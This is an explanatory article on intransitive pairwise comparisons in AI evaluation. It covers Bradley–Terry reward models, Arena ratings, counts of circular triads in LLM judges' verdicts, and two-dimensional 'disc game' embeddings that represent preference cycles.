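# Low-dimensional embeddings of intransitive comparisons in AI alignment and evaluation

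## What are intransitive comparisons, and what does it mean to embed them?

A pairwise comparison is a judgment or result that picks a winner between two items, such as two chess players or two chatbot answers. It may come with a probability, as when 60% of readers prefer one answer to the other. Comparisons are intransitive when they form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, so no ranking fits the results. An embedding represents each item with a few numbers, from which a fixed formula computes every comparison. AI developers use pairwise comparisons to train language models and to rank finished ones, usually with a method that gives each item only one number.

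Take three responses, A, B and C, that a language model has written to the same question. A hundred people compare each pair. Sixty prefer A to B, sixty prefer B to C, and sixty prefer C to A. Suppose each response had a score r, and the response with the higher score won. Then:

- A beats B and B beats C, so r(A) > r(B) > r(C), and therefore r(A) > r(C).
- C beats A, so r(C) > r(A).

No three numbers satisfy both lines. More votes would not help, and neither would a finer scale.

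A loop of this kind is a cycle. Comparisons are transitive if X beats Z whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, which rules out cycles. A tournament assigns exactly one winner to every pair of items. Three items make three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible tournaments. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction.

Larger tournaments can have longer cycles, but any tournament with a cycle also has a cycle of three, so it is enough to look for those. *A Theory of Tournament Representations* (Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir, 2021) gives the cycle of three as the forbidden pattern for transitive tournaments. To see why a longer cycle always contains one of three, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. The same comparison shortens any longer cycle, and repeating it eventually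 gives a cycle of three.

### Strength of preference and the Bradley–Terry model

A tournament discards the margin. A 60% favourite and a 95% favourite both go into the table as winners. The log-odds score keeps the margin: it is the natural logarithm of the win probability divided by the loss probability. An even contest has a score of 0, a 60% favourite 0.41, a 73% favourite 1, and a 95% favourite 2.94. Swapping the two items only reverses the sign, since a 60% chance for A is a 40% chance for B. The three responses above give this table, with the row item's score against the column item:

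| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| B | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |

Each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, which makes the table a skew-symmetric matrix. Any set of win probabilities strictly between 0% and 100% yields such a matrix.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, fills in this table from one score per item. The probability that A beats B is

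P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where exp(x) is e to the power x. If A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same percentages, because only differences count.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds score of A against B is r(A) − r(B), a special case that *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generalises. Log-odds scores therefore add up along a chain. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. Around a closed loop the scores must sum to zero. In the cycle they sum to 3 × 0.41, or about 1.22, so the model cannot fit these scores. Each response has won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are all equal and the predicted probability is 50% for every pair, even though each pair has a clear favourite.

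Any model that feeds the difference between two scores into a rising curve puts the items in a single order, whichever curve it uses. The older Thurstone model, for example, uses the normal distribution instead of the Bradley–Terry model's logistic function, but it also produces a single order.

Some authors call comparisons "intransitive" even when they contain no cycle. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) defines stochastic transitivity as a condition on probabilities: a ranking exists, and every player beats a lower-ranked opponent at least as often as a higher-ranked one. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. The order A, B, C fits all three winners, but A beats C less often than it beats B, which violates the condition. With equally many comparisons per pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit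 gives 61%, 61% and 72% for the same three matchups. It gets the order right but makes the closest matchup, A against C, look the most one-sided. Every cycle violates stochastic transitivity, but many violations are not cycles, so the number of cycles is not an estimate of the number of violations, or vice versa.

### Where AI developers use such comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a language model towards what people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow a user's instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Third, they sample responses from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and use the ratings to adjust the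 language model.

According to Lambert, most preference tuning relies on Bradley–Terry reward models. In training, each comparison raises the score of the response people chose and lowers the score of the one they rejected. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, these changes cancel out. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method without a separate reward model, has the same problem because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it still assumes the Bradley–Terry form.

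Ranking finished models is the other large use. The best-known example is Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and then votes for one answer, calls a tie or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. A tournament doesn't allow ties, and analysts commonly count a tie as half a win for each side. Arena uses the votes to compute a Bradley–Terry rating for each model, according to its *FAQ*.

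The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. It reduces the 90,951 possible pairs of models to 427 ratings. The top model was rated 1,527 and the runner-up 1,520. On the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, a 7-point lead means a 51% chance of winning a vote.

### Embeddings and their dimension

An embedding assigns a vector to each item and compares items by applying a fixed formula to their vectors. Its dimension is the number of coordinates per item. A map, for example, is a two-dimensional embedding of cities. Each city has two coordinates, and the formula computes the straight-line distance between any two cities. The Bradley–Terry model is a one-dimensional embedding that compares two items by subtracting their coordinates.

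Giving each response several coordinates is not enough to represent a cycle. Some reward models score a response on several qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and then combine the scores with weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, observe that these models are still transitive, because the weighted total is a single number. To represent a cycle, the formula must make the coordinates of one response interact with those of the other, so that the outcome is more than a difference between two totals. It must also change sign when the two responses swap places. Zhang and colleagues call vectors that they combine in this way preference embeddings, and two coordinates per response are enough for the cycle of A, B and C.

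Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n coordinates per item are enough to reproduce any table of log-odds scores among n items exactly. But that takes about four times as many numbers as the table has pairs, so it compresses nothing. An embedding is useful when its dimension stays small as the number of items grows. For example, four coordinates for each of the 427 models on the text leaderboard would be 1,708 numbers for 90,951 pairs. If the coordinates fit well, we can also use them to predict results for pairs that nobody has compared.

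Embedding responses also saves computation. A model that reads two responses side by side and predicts the winner can represent cycles, but it needs 45 readings to compare every pair among ten responses. An embedding model reads each response once, ten readings in all, and the formula then predicts the winner of each pair with almost no further computation.

### Three standards of faithfulness

The loosest standard for an embedding is that it preserves the winner of every pair. The number computed for A against B must be positive when A beats B and negative when A loses, but its size does not matter. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, then scores of 2, 1 and 0 meet this standard, and so do scores of 200, 1 and 0. Rajkumar and colleagues use this standard when they ask whether a tournament fits into a given number of dimensions.

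Getting the strength of each preference right is a stricter requirement than getting the winners right. The computed number must equal the log-odds score, so that a 60% favourite comes out at 60%. Lee and Chen use this standard when they estimate a whole skew-symmetric table, judging the estimate by how far its probabilities are from the true ones. An embedding with the right strengths always has the right winners, but the converse is false. In the example, the fit had the right winners but gave 61%, 61% and 72% for contests whose true probabilities were 73%, 73% and 60%.

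Matching distances is a standard for a different kind of data, in which judges rate how different two responses are without saying which is better. The embedding must place the responses so that the distances between them match the ratings. Even a perfect match gives no information about which response wins, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. "Distortion" is the general term for an embedding's error under any of these standards, so it means little unless the reader knows whether the errors are in winners, strengths or distances.

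### Transitivity and the triangle inequality

The triangle inequality is easy to confuse with transitivity because both concern three items at a time. It requires the distance from A to C to be at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The triangle inequality applies to symmetric distances, whereas transitivity applies to directed comparisons, where the order of the two items matters.

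The three responses with 60% majorities break transitivity. Judgments of difference can also break the triangle inequality. Suppose A is a recipe in prose, B is the same recipe in verse, and C is a poem about the sea. A judge might rate the difference between A and B as 1, since the content is the same, the difference between B and C as 1, since both are poems, and the difference between A and C as 3, since they have nothing in common. The direct route from A to C is then longer than the route through B, which adds up to 2. No three points in ordinary space of any dimension have these distances.

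Intransitivity and violations of the triangle inequality can each occur without the other. In the table for the cycle, only the signs encode the cycle. If we drop the minus signs, every pair is 0.41 apart, and the three points form an equilateral triangle, which satisfies the triangle inequality. If instead A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 95% of the time, the comparisons are transitive, with the ranking A, B, C. But their strengths are 1, 1 and 2.94, which violate the triangle inequality as distances because 2.94 is greater than 1 + 1.

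The two failures therefore need different geometries. A formula for cycles must give opposite answers for (A, B) and (B, A), which the direction of rotation in a plane can provide. A formula for the recipe and the two poems must give the same answer in both orders and still let the detour be shorter than the direct route. This is possible in a pseudo-Euclidean space, where some coordinates reduce the squared distance.

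## Where do cycles come from, and how common are they?

A cycle can arise because one judge weighs several attributes, because voters disagree, because items win by different strategies, or because of noise and presentation order. Any of these could produce three 60% majorities in a loop, like those for the responses A, B and C, so one cannot infer the cause from the percentages alone.

### One judge who weighs several attributes

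The classic experiment is in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky, a psychologist, asked students to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first gamble paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later one paid 25 cents less but had a 1/24 higher chance of winning, so the fifth paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The students saw the payoff as a number and the chance as the shaded part of a wheel, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to see. A student who goes by payoff when the chances look alike, and by chance when they clearly differ, prefers each gamble to the next but the fifth to the first. Tversky tested 18 students in a preliminary session, selected eight whose choices leaned this way, and showed them each pair 20 times. Most of the eight chose in roughly this pattern.

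In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober disputed Tversky's conclusion. People often choose differently when they see the same pair again, so Tversky used the percentage of trials on which they chose each option. These percentages can form a loop even if a person always has a ranking but changes it between trials. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested for percentages that no mixture of rankings could produce. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so across any mixture of rankings the three percentages add up to at most 200%. A mixture could produce three 60% preferences, which add up to 180%, but not three 73% preferences, which add up to 219%. They concluded that the published data, including Tversky's, gave no clear evidence that anyone holds cyclic preferences. In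 their own experiment, a mixture of rankings fitted nearly all the participants.

Passing this test is weak evidence of transitivity, however. A person who holds the cycle but picks the wrong option 40% of the time also produces three 60% preferences. The test can detect a strong cycle, but it cannot distinguish a weak one from a transitive ranking that changes between choices.

### Voters, strategies and noise

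The same arithmetic applies to a crowd, with people in place of trials. Suppose one reader ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority is cyclic although every reader is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet studied such majorities in 1785. The 180% in the running example is below the limit, so a hundred consistent readers could have cast those votes.

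Cycles can also arise without any judge. In a strategy game, an early attack may beat investing in growth, growth may beat a cautious defence, and the defence may beat the early attack. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on games in which such cycles were most common among strategies of middling strength and rarer among very weak and very strong ones.

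Noise is probably the most common cause of cycles. Two of the eight possible tournaments on three items are cycles, so a judge who flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time. Presentation order can produce them more often. A judge that always picks the answer it reads first will produce a cycle every time if the prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A. Collecting more votes in the same orders would reproduce the cycle, but showing each pair in both orders would reveal the bias.

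### Counting cycles

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced the standard count of circular triads, which are sets of three items that form a cycle, in 1940. The items in any longer cycle in a tournament include a circular triad, so a tournament with no circular triads is a ranking. Each item's number of wins is enough to calculate the count, without inspecting every triple.

Take five items whose results follow the ranking A, B, C, D, E, except that E beats A. A 1 means that the row item wins:

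| | A | B | C | D | E | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

In a transitive triple, exactly one item beats both of the others. In a circular triad, none does. An item with s wins beats both members of s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so it is the top item of that many transitive triples. Here A and B each top three, C tops one, and D and E top none, which makes seven. Five items make ten triples, so three are circular: A, B, E; A, C, E; and A, D, E. With n items, and s(i) wins for item i, the number of circular triads is

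T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(i)(s(i) − 1)/2.

The coefficient of consistency, ζ, compares this count with the largest possible one:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max,

where T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of items and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. A ranking has ζ = 1, and a tournament with as many cycles as possible has ζ = 0. For five items T_max is 5, so the example has ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. That is a harsh verdict on a table in which reversing one result out of ten would restore a perfect ranking. One upset between distant items creates many triads at once, and in a small tournament each of them weighs heavily.

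*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) also uses the inconsistency rate r, the share of all triples that are circular. Here r is 3/10, or 30%. As the number of items grows, ζ approaches 1 − 4r, so studies that report different measures can be compared. A judge who flips coins makes about a quarter of triples circular, so ζ is close to 0 in a large tournament.

### How often do AI judges produce cycles?

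Xu and colleagues tested two AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of a person. The judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. For each instruction, each judge compared three models' answers in pairs, twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged its preferences.

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models' answers were cyclic on 4% of instructions when the models clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21–23% of instructions whether the models were similar or not, which is close to the 25% expected from random choices. Answer order explains much of this. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the answers changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's winner for at least one of the three pairs. But order was not the only cause, because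 GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its three verdicts.

Averaging over the whole benchmark largely removed the cycles. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models this way, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and found no cycle among the overall win rates. The win rates still showed smaller deviations from a Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's, so the predicted win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus is 68%, but the observed rate was 72%.

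The rate of cycles also depends on how a judge's output becomes a verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the probabilities that a judge assigns to its possible verdicts or scores. Cycles are impossible if the judge scores each answer alone and the higher average wins, but they can occur if we compare whole distributions of scores. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give A a 2, 4 or 9, B a 1, 6 or 8, and C a 3, 5 or 7. Every average is 5, but if we draw one score for each answer, A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five and C beats A in five.

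In practice this hardly ever happened. Wang and colleagues measured intransitivity on MT-Bench, a set of questions with several models' answers to each. Each cell gives the rate when the judge reasoned in writing first, and then the rate when it did not:

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score answers separately, then compare the distributions as above | 0.6%, 0.2% | 0.1%, 0.0% |
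| Compare side by side in both orders, average the probabilities, then pick a winner | 0.7%, 0.3% | 4.0%, 2.3% |
| Compare side by side, pick a winner in each order, then combine the two | 2.6%, 2.2% | 23.4%, 21.8% |

The small model Llama-3.1-8B looks almost perfectly transitive or almost random depending on the method. Part of the difference comes from the definition of a violation, since Wang and colleagues also count cases where A beats B, B ties with C, and A only ties with C. Their method records a tie if the judge picks a different winner in each order, so an order-sensitive judge can have many violations without a single true cycle. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties account for 85–90% of transitivity violations. Written reasoning raised the violation rate in all the side-by-side comparisons, and Xu and colleagues likewise found that it produced more cycles,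 though it reduced order effects.

Other measured rates fall between these extremes. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found violations in 10.8% of cases for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for the larger Llama-3-70B, again with a definition that lets ties count. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. GPT-4o is the oldest of these three, so newer judges are not reliably more consistent. *Pair Difficulty Matters* reports that more capable judges are not reliably more consistent either.

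Even when few triples are circular, many documents can have at least one circular triple. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of triples were circular, but 33–50% of documents had at least one. Gupta and Kumar take this as a sign that low averages hide widespread inconsistency. However, much of the gap arises because eight summaries make 56 triples per document. If cycles occurred independently, a rate of 0.8% would put at least one in about 36% of documents. Llama-3.1-70B, the judge with that rate, had at least one in 33%.

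Mistral-Small's cycles were concentrated in a few documents, which its average rate of 4.1% doesn't show. If cycles were spread evenly, that rate would put at least one in about 90% of documents, but only half had one. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were circular, compared with an average of 14 for random choices and a maximum of 20 for eight items. Summaries of nearly equal quality are a likely cause. Llama-3.1-70B had cycles in two thirds of documents when judging fluency, on which the summaries barely differed.

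The most recent full count of circular triples is in *JEV versus LLMs* (October 2026), which compares a judge called JEV with large language models on replications of political science studies. JEV compared every pair among 80 responses, and 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.78%) were circular, which gives ζ = 0.970.

JEV's strengths of preference were less consistent than its choices of winner, and about 20% of the triples that the paper checked violated stochastic transitivity. Among 27,367 pairs that JEV judged in both orders, its winner changed in 37% of cases where it gave its choice a probability below 50% (possible because it could also choose a tie) and in none where the probability was above 95%. By the paper's figures, the least confident fifth of pairs accounts for about 84% of all the changes.

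### A consistent judge need not be a stable one

Cycles show whether a judge contradicts itself within one set of comparisons, not whether it would produce the same ranking next time. A judge that follows a new random ranking each day has no cycles within a day, but its rankings are unstable. If a judge always gives the same answers and they contain many cycles, any fixed method will still turn them into the same ranking every time.

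Pokharel and colleagues tested this on decisions where rankings matter. They gave three small language models, with seven to eight billion parameters each, records of households that had applied for homeless services in St. Louis and asked which of two households was more vulnerable. They also gave the models records from a Boston emergency department and asked which of two patients should be seen first. The models compared a random 40% of all pairs, and an algorithm turned the results into a ranking. The researchers repeated this with a new random sample and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

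| Judge | Families: ζ | Families: τ | Emergency patients: ζ | Emergency patients: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.839 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

On families, the judge with the most cycles gave the most stable ranking. On emergency patients, the order is the same, but the three values of τ differ by only 0.002, too little to distinguish the judges. Across all the data sets, the coefficients imply that roughly 2–5% of triples were circular.

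Ranking stability also depends on the amount of data. In simulations by Pokharel and colleagues with ζ fixed at 0.5, agreement between repeated rankings rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to 0.79 with 100, because each item took part in more comparisons. Collecting more comparisons should help stabilize the rankings of a judge with a high ζ, but more comparisons of the same kind will not raise a low ζ.

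One of Pokharel and colleagues' inferences is doubtful. They conclude that the models' errors do not follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, in which close pairs are the hardest to judge, because the share of circular triads stayed level as the number of households or patients grew but fell towards zero in their Bradley–Terry simulations. In the simulations, though, each added item extended the range of scores, so most triples became easy to judge. In the real data, they varied the size by drawing random subsets of a fixed list, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the whole list, whatever the judge's pattern of errors.

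### Telling a cycle from sampling noise

Suppose again that a hundred readers vote on each pair and each favourite wins 60 to 40. If readers were evenly split on a pair, the named favourite would get at least 60 votes about 2.8% of the time. The cycle is real only if all three links are real, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest link. With ten votes per pair and three 6–4 wins, chance alone would produce each link 38% of the time, so the loop is very weak evidence of a real cycle. Someone who searches thousands of triples for loops needs much wider margins, since many will pass a 2.8% threshold by luck.

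It is easier to show that one score per item does not fit. The log-odds around the 60% loop sum to 1.22, but the Bradley–Terry model requires them to sum to zero. With a hundred votes per pair, that gap is 3.4 standard errors, compared with 4.2 for the earlier transitive example, which had win rates of 73%, 73% and 60%. A test of fit can therefore reject the single-score model more firmly for a transitive table than for a cyclic one.

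Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, provide such a test for the Bradley–Terry model, the Thurstone model and others of that kind. It works as follows:

1. Split the votes for each pair into two halves.
2. Fit one score per item to the first half.
3. Use the second half to estimate the squared gap between the real win probabilities and those that the scores predict, summed over all pairs.
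4. Simulate many data sets in which a single-score model is true, and reject the model if the real gap exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

Makur and Singh applied their test to public votes on chatbots from the site now called Arena. For small groups of frequently compared models, about 10% of random splits exceeded the test's threshold. For 21 models, about 60% did, under both the Bradley–Terry and the Thurstone curve. They suggest that a single score per model is accurate for groups of about nine models.

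This is evidence from human votes that one number per model is too few, but it does not count cycles. Makur and Singh separated votes by which model's answer came first, so a tendency among voters to favour the first answer would also count as misfit. Counting cycles in individual voters' preferences would need different data, because each vote compares only two answers.

### Should cycles be removed or modelled?

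Wang and colleagues consider transitivity generally desirable and a mark of a capable judge, at least until someone assembles a set of genuinely cyclic human preferences. The measurements give this view some support, since cycles are concentrated among near-ties and were more common in several of the weaker judges. Cycles can also do harm. Pokharel and colleagues point out that when a household is caught in a cycle, its place in the queue depends on how the ranking method happens to break the cycle.

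The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes put forward in 1955. Suppose someone holds C, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap to something they prefer. A trader offers B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent, then C for A and a cent. The person accepts each offer and ends up with C again, three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the process.

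Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that a person who sees the whole series of trades coming can refuse the first one. Włodek Rabinowicz answered in 2000 with a version of the pump that works even on someone who looks ahead. Another reply is that A offered against B may be a different option from A offered against C, in which case there is no cycle. But if any difference in context makes a new option, no set of choices could violate transitivity.

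The money pump argument does not apply to pooled votes, because a group of consistent readers has no shared money to lose and none of its members has made a mistake. The argument is also about how people should choose, whereas a preference model has to predict how people or judges do choose. Wang and colleagues accept that a fully general model of preferences must be able to represent cycles.

Removing a cycle also means overruling a majority of readers on one pair. If all three majorities are 60%, that is 60 readers out of 100, and the data give no reason to choose one pair over another. Gupta and Kumar tried an automatic repair that reverses as few of a judge's verdicts as possible, and compared the resulting rankings of the eight summarising systems with human ones. The repaired ranking agreed with the human ranking better than a simple count of wins did for one of the four judges, worse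 for another and equally well for the other two. Each difference was a single pair out of 28.

Both camps can agree that cycles are errors if they disappear when the judge sees each pair again in both orders. They disagree about the cycles that remain, such as those GPT-4-Turbo still produced after the order of the answers was swapped. If a judge returns the same cycle of three answers each time, any model that gives each answer a single score will get at least one of the three winners wrong.

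## How can a cycle be drawn as points in a plane?

A single score places the items along a line, and on a line one end always wins. A second number per item is enough to close the line into a loop. Give each item i two coordinates, u(i) and v(i), and draw it as an arrow from the origin to the point (u, v). The score of i over j is the cross product of the two arrows:

s(i, j) = u(i)v(j) − v(i)u(j).

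Swapping i and j reverses the sign, as a log-odds score requires. The formula also has a geometric form:

s(i, j) = length of i × length of j × sine of the angle from i to j,

with angles running anticlockwise. The sine is positive between 0° and 180°, so an item beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to everything less than half a turn behind it. If three items sit a third of a turn apart, each beats the next one round.

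Take a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each option beats its victim 90% of the time.

1. The log-odds score of a 90% favourite is ln 9, or 2.197.
2. Point rock at 0°, scissors at 120° and paper at 240°, and give all three arrows the same length L.
3. The score of rock over scissors is then L² × sin 120°, or 0.866 L². Setting this to 2.197 gives L = 1.593.

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.593 | 0 |
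| Scissors | −0.796 | 1.379 |
| Paper | −0.796 | −1.379 |

For rock against scissors, the cross product is 1.593 × 1.379 − 0 × (−0.796) = 2.197, and the other two pairs give the same number. The responses A, B and C, with their 60% majorities, need the same three angles but a length of only 0.68. In the real game rock always beats scissors, and because the log-odds of a certain win are infinite, no arrow is long enough. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls this construction the disc game and places rock-paper-scissors in it. The paper also allows a different score, the win probability minus one half. On that scale a certain win scores 0.5, and arrows of length 0.76 are enough.

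Zhang and colleagues use the same formula for AI responses. Strang, SeWell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Principal Trade-off Analysis* that the formula is equivalent to an earlier model of matchups called blade-chest-inner.

The score s(i, j) is twice the area of the triangle with corners at i, j and the origin, and is negative if the path from the origin to i to j runs clockwise. Two items on the same line through the origin make a flat triangle, so they tie. An item at the origin ties with every other item. For arrows of given lengths, the advantage is largest when they are a quarter turn apart. As Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Disc Game Dynamics*, the scores along a closed path sum to twice the area that the path encloses. The triangle of rock, scissors and paper has an area of 3.30, and the three scores sum to 6.59.

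Other formulas also change sign when the items swap places, but Lechon-Alonso and colleagues derive this one from a requirement about improvement. Suppose a competitor can shift its position slightly to do better against a given opponent. If the best direction depends only on the competitor's own position, the comparisons must come from a single rating. If it depends only on the opponent's position, they must come from cross products, possibly with a rating added. For this formula in the plane, the best direction against an opponent at (u, v) is always (v, −u), a quarter turn clockwise from the opponent's arrow.

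### The Bradley–Terry model as a straight line

Give every item the second coordinate 1 and use its score r as the first. The cross product becomes

s(i, j) = r(i) × 1 − 1 × r(j) = r(i) − r(j),

which is the Bradley–Terry model. Its items all lie on a horizontal line one unit above the origin. A closed path along a straight line encloses no area, which is the geometric reason why Bradley–Terry scores must sum to zero around any loop. Any other straight line that misses the origin works as well. The score is then the distance between the two items along the line, multiplied by the line's distance from the origin.

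### Two coordinates without a cycle

Items that leave the straight line do not have to form a cycle. Take the earlier ranking A, B, C with win rates of 73%, 73% and, for A against C, only 60%. These points reproduce its log-odds of 1, 1 and 0.405 exactly:

| | u | v | u/v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.203 | 4.93 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0.203 | −4.93 |

A and C are almost half a turn apart, so the sine of the angle between them is small and A has only a slight advantage over C. If A and C move down together, they tie when their second coordinates reach zero, because they are then exactly opposite each other. When those coordinates reach −0.203, C beats A 60% of the time, while A still beats B and B still beats C. The ranking has become a cycle because the triangle ABC now contains the origin.

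When all second coordinates are positive, there is a simple way to see that the items have a ranking. Dividing and multiplying by v(i)v(j) gives

s(i, j) = v(i)v(j) × (u(i)/v(i) − u(j)/v(j)).

The factor v(i)v(j) is positive, so the item with the larger ratio u/v wins, and the ratios rank all the items. The ratios alone do not determine how strongly one item beats another, because v(i)v(j) differs from pair to pair. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, interpret the ratio as a player's strength and v as its consistency. A player with a large v beats weaker opponents more reliably and loses more reliably to stronger ones.

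They also prove that points in one plane give either a ranking of all the items or a loop that runs through every item. The result depends on where the origin lies relative to the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. If the origin is outside the shape, some line through the origin has every item on the same side. Rotating the picture can then make all the second coordinates positive without changing any cross product, so the items have a ranking. If the origin is inside the shape, the gap in angle between each item and the next is less than half a turn. Each item therefore beats the next in order of angle, and the last beats the first, which completes the loop. The only exceptions are borderline cases with the origin on the edge of the shape.

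A single score per player can misstate the order of the players as well as the gaps between them. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player games where this happens. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with a probability of 55% each, and player 2 beats player 3 with a probability of 95%. Ranked by who is favored against whom, the order is 1, 2, 3. But if every pair plays equally often, player 2 wins 70% of its games and player 1 wins 55%, because player 2 beats player 3 so often. The Elo ratings used in chess, which follow the Bradley–Terry formula, therefore put player 2 first and give it a 61% chance of beating player 1, when its actual chance is 45%. Representing the players as points in a single plane reproduces all three probabilities.

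Bertrand and colleagues argue that many real games are transitive but not additive. In their single-plane embeddings of Go and StarCraft II programs, the origin lay outside the shape. They also used 4.7 million games between strong players on the chess site Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. Among chess players who had met more than 80 times, all the second coordinates were positive. The StarCraft players were less clearly ordered, even with more than 200 meetings per pair. This evidence is incomplete because they call a game transitive if the largest plane in its table is ordered, and smaller planes could still contain cycles, particularly among closely matched players.

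### More than one plane

Since a plane holds either a ranking or a loop through all its items, it cannot hold a champion who beats every member of a cycle. The cycle surrounds the origin, so wherever the champion stands, at least one member is less than half a turn behind it and wins. Huang and colleagues raise this as a problem for preference models. A second plane solves it in this case. Suppose D beats A, B and C 90% of the time each, while A, B and C keep their cycle of 60% majorities:

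| | Plane 1 | Plane 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D | (1.951, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A | (0, 1.126) | (0.684, 0) |
| B | (0, 1.126) | (−0.342, 0.593) |
| C | (0, 1.126) | (−0.342, −0.593) |

The score of one item over another is now the sum of two cross products, one from each plane. In plane 1, D beats the other three by 1.951 × 1.126 = 2.197, and they tie with one another because they share a point. In plane 2, D is at the origin and ties with the other three, which form their cycle.

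Every table of log-odds scores breaks up like this. The normal form of a skew-symmetric matrix writes the table as a sum of planes,

s(i, j) = Σₖ [uₖ(i)vₖ(j) − vₖ(i)uₖ(j)],

where k numbers the planes, and n items need at most n/2 of them, rounded down. To find the planes, one computes the eigenvalues of the table. For a skew-symmetric matrix, the nonzero eigenvalues are imaginary and come in pairs, iω and −iω. Each pair gives one plane. The real and imaginary parts of its eigenvector, scaled to length one and multiplied by √ω, are the u and v coordinates of the items, up to the direction of rotation. The size of ω shows how much the plane contributes to the table. In the example it is 3.81 for the champion's plane and 0.70 for the cycle's.

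The decomposition is a textbook result. *From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games* (2026) traces its recent use in game theory from Balduzzi and others in 2018 to Strang, Lechon-Alonso and their colleagues. Strang and colleagues compare it to principal component analysis, which summarises data by a few uncorrelated directions in order of importance, whereas the decomposition uses uncorrelated planes.

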